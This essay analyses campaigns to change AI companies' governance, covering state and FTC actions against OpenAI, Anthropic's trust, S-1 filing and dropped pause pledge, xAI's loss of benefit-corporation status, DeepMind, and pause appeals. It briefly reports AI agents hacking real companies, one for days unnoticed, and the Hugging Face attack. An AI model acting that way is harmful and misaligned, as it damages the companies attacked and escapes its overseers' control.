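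Fifteen states, led by Iowa, wrote to OpenAI in August with their demands. The Pennsylvania Attorney General noted that OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. A letter cannot compel a company to act, but it puts the company on notice that its records may become evidence, which would make destroying them look much worse.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer law, has opened an investigation into the whole AI industry. It can order companies across the country to produce documents, so it could learn whether Anthropic, Google and xAI have had incidents like OpenAI's. Myrow warns that such investigations can take years. The FTC has not announced any governance changes that it wants companies to make.

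In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, signed a voluntary White House accord under which the companies would have internal controls, a board committee and an outside auditor. The accord includes more governance measures than regulators sought in most of their investigations, but nobody can sue a company for breaking it. It also adds little at OpenAI, which already has a safety committee with power to halt releases. An independent auditor would be a bigger change at xAI, where Musk holds most of the votes in the parent company, but only if he gave the auditor access to important information.

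| Action | Power used | Governance change sought | Result by mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's suit | Consumer and nuisance law | Enforceable duties on testing and monitoring | No ruling |
| Investigation by 42 states | Subpoena | None announced | OpenAI says it is cooperating |
| Ten states' letter to the securities regulator | Request to another agency | Disclosure and management of Altman's conflicts | Nothing visible while the filing is confidential |
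| Fifteen states' letter to OpenAI | Warning of possible enforcement | Protection for staff who report wrongdoing | No enforceable commitment |
| FTC investigation | Federal consumer law | None announced | Still open |
| White House accord | Persuasion | Board committee and outside auditor | Signed, but unenforceable |

### How far campaigners prompted these actions

According to the Economic Security Project, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition asked Bonta in May 2026 for a valuation of the charity's assets and a check on whether the Foundation's structure and its compliance with the MOU were enough to prevent conflicts. ArcaMax reports that the coalition's letter cited Musk's lawsuit, which had failed the week before.

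Bonta's suit does none of this. He announced a formal investigation in September, after the attack, and then sued over testing, about which the coalition had made no requests. The attack explains his timing better than the letter does. The nonprofits' own lawsuit could not have prompted his, because he served his subpoena six weeks before they filed.

The Midas Project has a somewhat better claim to have anticipated Bonta's argument. In February it accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments, which Fortune noted had become legally binding under SB 53. Bonta's allegation about missing monitoring is similar but concerns a different failure. He has not credited the group, and lawyers investigating a company's safety would read its safety policy without being prompted.

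The influence of insiders is the easiest to trace. The introduction to the state's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The state's lawyers evidently thought that this would help persuade a judge. The quotation doesn't show that the warning made Bonta sue, but the employees gave him words that would carry less weight from an outsider. Florida also relied on warnings from experts inside and outside OpenAI, arguing that the company had disregarded them.

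In their letter, which the Iowa Attorney General published, the 15 states cited a Reuters report that an agent had spent days hacking a company and that OpenAI had failed to notice for a week. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) gives OpenAI's lack of oversight and transparency as the reason for acting and credits no advocacy group.

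The ten states' letter to the securities regulator resembles The OpenAI Files, which had documented Altman's business interests a year earlier. The letter arrived while witnesses in Musk's trial were testifying about those interests. The idea for it could have originated in The OpenAI Files, the testimony or ordinary news coverage, but no public record shows where it came from.

No campaign has a documented link to the 42-state investigation, the FTC's investigation or the White House accord. It is unclear when the FTC's investigation began. Myrow describes it as following the Hugging Face attack, whereas Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. Employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition in July had asked the government to control how fast AI develops. Even if the petition helped bring the companies to the White House, the signatories did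 not get what they had asked for, because the accord lets the companies set their own pace.

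## Comparing campaigns that succeeded with campaigns that failed

Most of the evidence so far comes from OpenAI, where a charity, two attorneys general and a financing deadline gave critics unusual opportunities to influence the company. Taken alone, this evidence might overstate how often pressure on AI developers works. Critics of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had fewer such opportunities, critics of xAI were unaware that there was anything to oppose, and people who asked the whole industry to stop had no particular company to bargain with.

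### Anthropic's trust and its unpublished terms

When Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it called the arrangement an experiment and admitted that stockholders could undo it. Under "failsafe" provisions, large enough supermajorities of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The required majorities would rise as the trust gained power. Anthropic did not disclose their size or publish the trust agreement.

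Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran a website that monitored AI companies' safety practices, argued in AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that the missing details could make the trust worthless. If a few investors such as Amazon and Google had enough votes to strip the trust of its powers, they might never have to use them, because the trustees would avoid provoking them. He wanted Anthropic to publish the agreement, promise to announce any changes, and say whether the trust had elected anyone. Failing that, an auditor could read the agreement and report on it. He did not insist on a stronger trust, and he accepted that someone might need to step in if the trustees behaved badly.

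He also inferred that Anthropic was keeping the details secret because they would look bad. That is possible, but private companies routinely keep investor agreements confidential, so the secrecy is weak evidence about the contents.

In June 2024 Stein-Perlman tried another approach and got the company's certificate of incorporation from the State of Delaware, which didn't require a leak. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) reported that changing the trust's rights in the certificate took the votes of at least 75% of the directors as well as a large stockholder vote. On a board of five, two dissenting directors could therefore block a change, which would protect the trust well once it had elected a majority. But stockholders might also have powers under the trust agreement, which was still secret.

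The trustees themselves had been slow to act. According to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, they had not replaced two of the original five members who had left, including Paul Christiano, whom the OpenAI Foundation later made a director. They had also left a board seat empty.

Anthropic later became more open about who the trustees were. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, had joined the trust. It also announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. In these announcements, Anthropic answered the easiest of Stein-Perlman's questions but did not explain how stockholders could overrule the trustees.

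*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), by a pseudonymous writer, found that the trust agreement was still unpublished on October 7. The current certificate had no provision for overriding the trust, so any such power had to be in that agreement. The certificate also mentioned a separate unpublished voting agreement, which could limit whom the trust may appoint.

loops noticed a more immediate problem too. The trust had the right to elect four of seven directors, but one of them, Jay Kreps, had resigned in May and the trust had not replaced him. That left three trust-elected directors on a board of six. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could generally break a tie, and the trust had not elected him. So for more than four months the trust had a majority of the seats but not of the people sitting in them.

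### What the share listing brought out

Preparing to sell shares to the public made Anthropic disclose more than it had in response to two years of criticism. Securities law requires a company to tell investors who controls it, and Anthropic did so on October 26 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Anthropic went public on November 19 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

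The filing partly showed who could overrule the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets it to mean that the founders can do so if the employees join them. The share structure fits this interpretation, since Anthropic created a Class E stock that lets employees vote "only on certain limited matters". Stein-Perlman had worried mainly about large outside investors. Anthropic says that its strategic business partners, a description that would fit Amazon and Google, are the main holders of a separate class with almost no voting rights.

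Giving this power to insiders makes a takeover by profit-seeking investors less likely. But the founders include the chief executive and the president, whom the trust's directors are supposed to supervise. Financial Express explains that each continuing founder has one vote in the company that holds their special share, so a majority of them decides how to cast their 50.1% of the general vote. The employees may not restrain them much either. When OpenAI's board fired its chief executive in 2023, 97% of the staff took his side.

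Anthropic promises in the filing that directors elected by the trust will be a majority of the "authorized" members of its board. "Authorized" refers to seats, including empty ones, so a vacancy like the one loops found would not break the promise.

KSL reports that, under the filing, the board will split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms once most of the founders have left and their special share no longer exists. A hostile buyer or dissatisfied shareholders would then need more than one annual election to replace the directors. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point, but he thinks its members look better suited to good corporate governance than to AI safety.

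Stein-Perlman deserves little credit for these disclosures, because Anthropic would have had to describe its voting structure even if nobody had criticized it. He contributed by identifying the important details before the filing appeared. He might have won more if investors had joined him in requesting the trust agreement while Anthropic still needed them to buy shares. There is no sign that they did, and they paid more than the advertised price range.

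### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models' abilities. It dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that stopping alone would let less careful developers set the pace.

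That argument has some merit, because a pause by one of several close competitors might delay dangerous systems very little. But Anthropic knew it had competitors when it made the promise. If each company will stop only when it is comfortably ahead, none will stop during a close race.

Critics had little chance to prevent the change because the old policy let Anthropic's board amend it after consulting the trust, without any outsider's agreement. Managers and directors reversed the promise when keeping it began to look expensive.

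In a September essay, Amodei urged the industry to slow down, writing that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Mowshowitz interpreted the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow down by itself. On the day of the listing, Amodei went further. "We will pace the training and deployment of AI systems," he said, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". He added that the company would not bend to business or political pressure (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*).

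This sounds close to the promise Anthropic had withdrawn nine months earlier, but he did not say what evidence would make the company stop or who would judge that evidence. Slowing down would also be very costly. According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. But the company warned investors that its public purpose might lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities, according to NDTV Profit, and that warning makes it harder for them to complain if it does.

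Amodei's statement could still have some legal weight. California is suing OpenAI partly for allegedly misleading the public about how carefully it tested its models. If that claim succeeds, a state could bring a similar one against a developer that promised to take as long as necessary and then didn't.

### How xAI stopped being a benefit corporation

xAI dropped its public benefit corporation (PBC) status in May 2024, and nobody campaigned against it because nobody outside the company seems to have noticed. CNBC reported the change in August 2025, some 15 months later. Musk's first lawsuit against OpenAI, which accused it of abandoning its founding mission, was still pending when his own company gave up its legal duty to consider the public.

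xAI didn't need a regulator's approval to stop being a benefit corporation. A Nevada company can end that status with a shareholder vote and a filing with the secretary of state, who records such filings without judging whether they serve the public. xAI had never been a charity, so it held no charitable assets for an attorney general to protect. Shareholders could have voted no or sued, but they had invested in a company that Musk controlled and had little reason to fight for a duty that might lower their returns.

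Losing PBC status may not have changed the company's behavior, because a PBC's duty to the public is very weak. Critics did lose a public commitment they could have quoted against the company, though most of them had not yet thought of using it.

The case also shows how much OpenAI's critics depended on the review by the attorneys general. Because OpenAI needed to satisfy two public officials, it had to explain its plan while the plan could still change. xAI could carry out its plan without explaining it beforehand, or at all.

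### DeepMind's failed attempt at independence

People inside a company can also ask for a change in governance and fail. DeepMind's founders sold their laboratory to Google in 2014 and then spent years negotiating for more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had considered, among other ideas, a legal structure used by nonprofit groups, because they did not think a single corporation should control the powerful AI they hoped to build. Google ended the talks, and DeepMind's managers told the staff that spring.

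The founders wanted something specific, knew the company well, and led researchers whom Google badly wanted to keep. On Belfield's account of scarce talent, they should have had a strong position. But they were asking Google to give up control of a business it owned outright and paid for. They had no outside deadline to exploit, and Google needed no official's consent to keep things as they were, so it could refuse simply by letting the talks run on.

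DeepMind's founders might have had more leverage in their talks with Google about independence if they had threatened to leave with their staff. The talks were private, so it isn't clear whether they did, and the threat would have been harder to carry out without a company like Microsoft waiting to hire everyone. In 2023 Google instead merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain.

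In August 2025, 60 members of the UK Parliament signed an open letter to Google DeepMind organized by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI. The company had promised at an international summit in Seoul the year before to be open about how it tested its models for serious risks, and the signatories accused it of breaking that promise. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish its model card, a document describing a model's tests and limits, until some weeks later.

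The signatories wanted Google to define when a model counts as deployed, commit to a timetable for publishing safety reports, and say which government bodies and independent testers had examined the model. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. The definition of deployment matters because a company that calls a release "experimental" can argue that the duty to report has not begun.

The 60 signatories were lawmakers, which made their letter sound more official than it was. The Seoul commitments were voluntary, and individual members of Parliament can't order a company to publish anything. They would have needed a law, and the government had not introduced one. Google published safety reports with some later models, but there is no public sign that it adopted the timetable the lawmakers wanted. It also had a commercial reason to publish the reports, since it wanted business customers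 to trust its products.

### Appeals to the whole industry

The Future of Life Institute published the best-known appeal to AI developers on March 22, 2023. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk.

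No major developer announced a pause. Sam Altman said the following month that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he presented this as the company's existing plan and criticized the letter for lacking technical detail. Musk, one of the most famous signatories, had already registered xAI in Nevada that March, so he was starting a competitor to the companies he was asking to pause.

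The letter specified what companies should stop and for how long. But a company that complied alone would have lost ground to its competitors, and the signatories could not stop the others from carrying on. They also could not threaten much harm to a company that refused. In Baron and Diermeier's terms, each company had far more to lose by conceding than by refusing.

In October 2025 the institute made a broader demand. Its Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on developing AI that far exceeds human abilities until there was broad scientific agreement that this could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. More than 100,000 people eventually signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. The statement was not addressed to any one company or government, and it gave no test for when a system becomes superintelligent. No government has adopted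 the ban.

Other campaigners went to the companies' offices to make it uncomfortable to refuse their demands. PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London offices in June 2025 over the same safety reports that the parliamentarians later wrote about. In September, Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco offices and called on the company to stop racing to build more powerful AI. Michael Trazzi started another outside Google DeepMind, and Denys Sheremet joined him.

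Trazzi asked for much less than Reichstadter did. He wanted Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, to say publicly that the company would stop releasing frontier models if the other major developers did the same. This promise would have required almost nothing of Google unless the others agreed, so it was a clever request under the bargaining model. Hassabis did not make the promise, and all three strikers ended their strikes without getting what they wanted.

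A hunger strike puts moral pressure on an employer and can make its staff uncomfortable, but it does not stop them from working. Three hunger strikers were also unlikely to worry Alphabet's investors. The strikers could have had more effect if employees had joined them or refused to work, as Google's staff did over smaller matters in 2018 and 2019.

### Twelve cases side by side

The table compares these cases with five from OpenAI and Google, with outcomes ranging from a complete refusal to a change of control. "Outside approval" means the company needed a public official's consent, at least in practice. "Documents" means critics produced records that most people had not seen. The outcome uses the five levels from wording to enforceable duty.

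| Case | Specific demand | Pending decision | Outside approval | Exit threat | Documents | Outcome | Still in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity keeps control of OpenAI, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Legal control, enforceable duties | Yes |
| OpenAI's assets go to independent charities, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | None | Not applicable |
| OpenAI drops its exit terms, 2024 | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Policy | As far as is known |
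| OpenAI reinstates Altman, 2023 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Board | Yes |
| Google leaves Project Maven, 2018 | Yes | Yes | No | In part | No | Policy | Contract ended, weapons pledge dropped |
| Anthropic publishes its trust's terms, 2024 | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | None from the campaign; later disclosure required by law | Disclosure remains public |
| xAI ends its PBC status, 2024 | No campaign | Yes | No | No | No | Duty to the public lost | Status not restored |
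| DeepMind gains independence, to 2021 | Yes | No | No | Not known | No | None | Not applicable |
| Google commits to safety reports on a timetable, 2025 | Yes | No | No | No | No | None known | Not applicable |
| Laboratories pause for six months, 2023 | Yes | No | No | No | No | None | Not applicable |
| Governments ban superintelligence, 2025 | In part | No | No | No | No | None | Not applicable |
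| Hunger strikers' demands, 2025 | In part | No | No | No | No | None | Not applicable |

Excluding xAI, where nobody campaigned, four of the 11 campaigns preceded a change that matched their main demand. All four had a specific demand, but so did five of the seven that failed. A specific demand may be necessary for success, but it does little to ensure it.

Timing better distinguishes the campaigns that succeeded from those that failed. Three of the four campaigns that applied pressure while a decision was pending succeeded, compared with one of the seven that didn't. That one was the campaign over OpenAI's exit agreements, where leaked documents forced a decision the company had not been planning to make. The xAI case shows that a pending decision doesn't help if critics don't know about it.

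The largest change came when a company needed public officials' consent. OpenAI's staff changed who sat on the board by threatening to leave, but not who had the right to appoint it. Documents helped change a policy at OpenAI, while at Anthropic outsiders learned more about the trust from them but its powers stayed the same. People with none of these three sources of pressure won nothing that can be traced to them.

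Campaigns could also fail when the company needed official consent. The California coalition lobbied the same attorney general about the same transaction as the people who wanted the charity to keep control. It probably failed because it wanted OpenAI to give up far more.

### How much twelve cases can prove

With so few cases, luck could produce a fairly convincing pattern. Suppose that the timing of a campaign made no difference and that the four successes had fallen at random among the 11 campaigns. The chance that three or more of them would land among the four with a pending decision is

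(C(4,3) × C(7,1) + C(4,4)) / C(11,4) = 29/330 ≈ 9%

C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k cases from n. A 9% chance is low enough to make the pattern interesting, but most researchers would want a lower one before relying on it.

The figure also depends on debatable coding. Google's military contract did not expire until the year after its staff protested, so one could argue that no decision was pending. Changing that entry alone would leave two successes among three pending cases, and the probability of getting at least two by chance would be 46/165, or about 28%. Other entries are just as debatable. OpenAI's staff made no organized threat to leave over the exit agreements, but managers may well have feared departures. Someone who gave the conditions less weight could code half a dozen cells differently without making an obvious mistake.

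The cases aren't independent, though that calculation assumes they are. Three of the four successes happened at OpenAI. Altman's firing drew attention to the charity's weakness, which prompted Public Citizen's first letter to California's attorney general. "Not for Private Gain" later used the exit agreements as evidence that the company needed supervision. Counting these as separate victories makes the pattern look stronger than it is. OpenAI was also unusual in being controlled by a charity, so success there is a poor guide to what critics could do at Google or xAI.

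Choosing different cases could also change the result. Like the boycott studies, the table leaves out failed campaigns that got little attention and private warnings that worked before the public heard of them.

Some of the campaigns in the "None" rows may need more time. California enacted protections for AI whistleblowers nearly 16 months after the "Right to Warn" letter, so anyone judging the letter after a year would have missed them. In January 2026, Hassabis said in an interview at Davos that he would favor a pause if every other company and country agreed to one. That is close to what Trazzi had demanded in his hunger strike four months earlier, although Hassabis was answering a hypothetical question and did not commit Google to anything.

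The 2023 pause letter is the hardest to judge. By September 2026 the head of Anthropic was urging the industry to slow down, an idea that most AI executives had rejected when the letter appeared. The signatories may have made it easier for him to say so. But by then AI agents had broken into real companies' systems, and more than a thousand people in the industry had signed their own petition. Either development alone could explain his change of emphasis, and he has not said that the letter influenced him.
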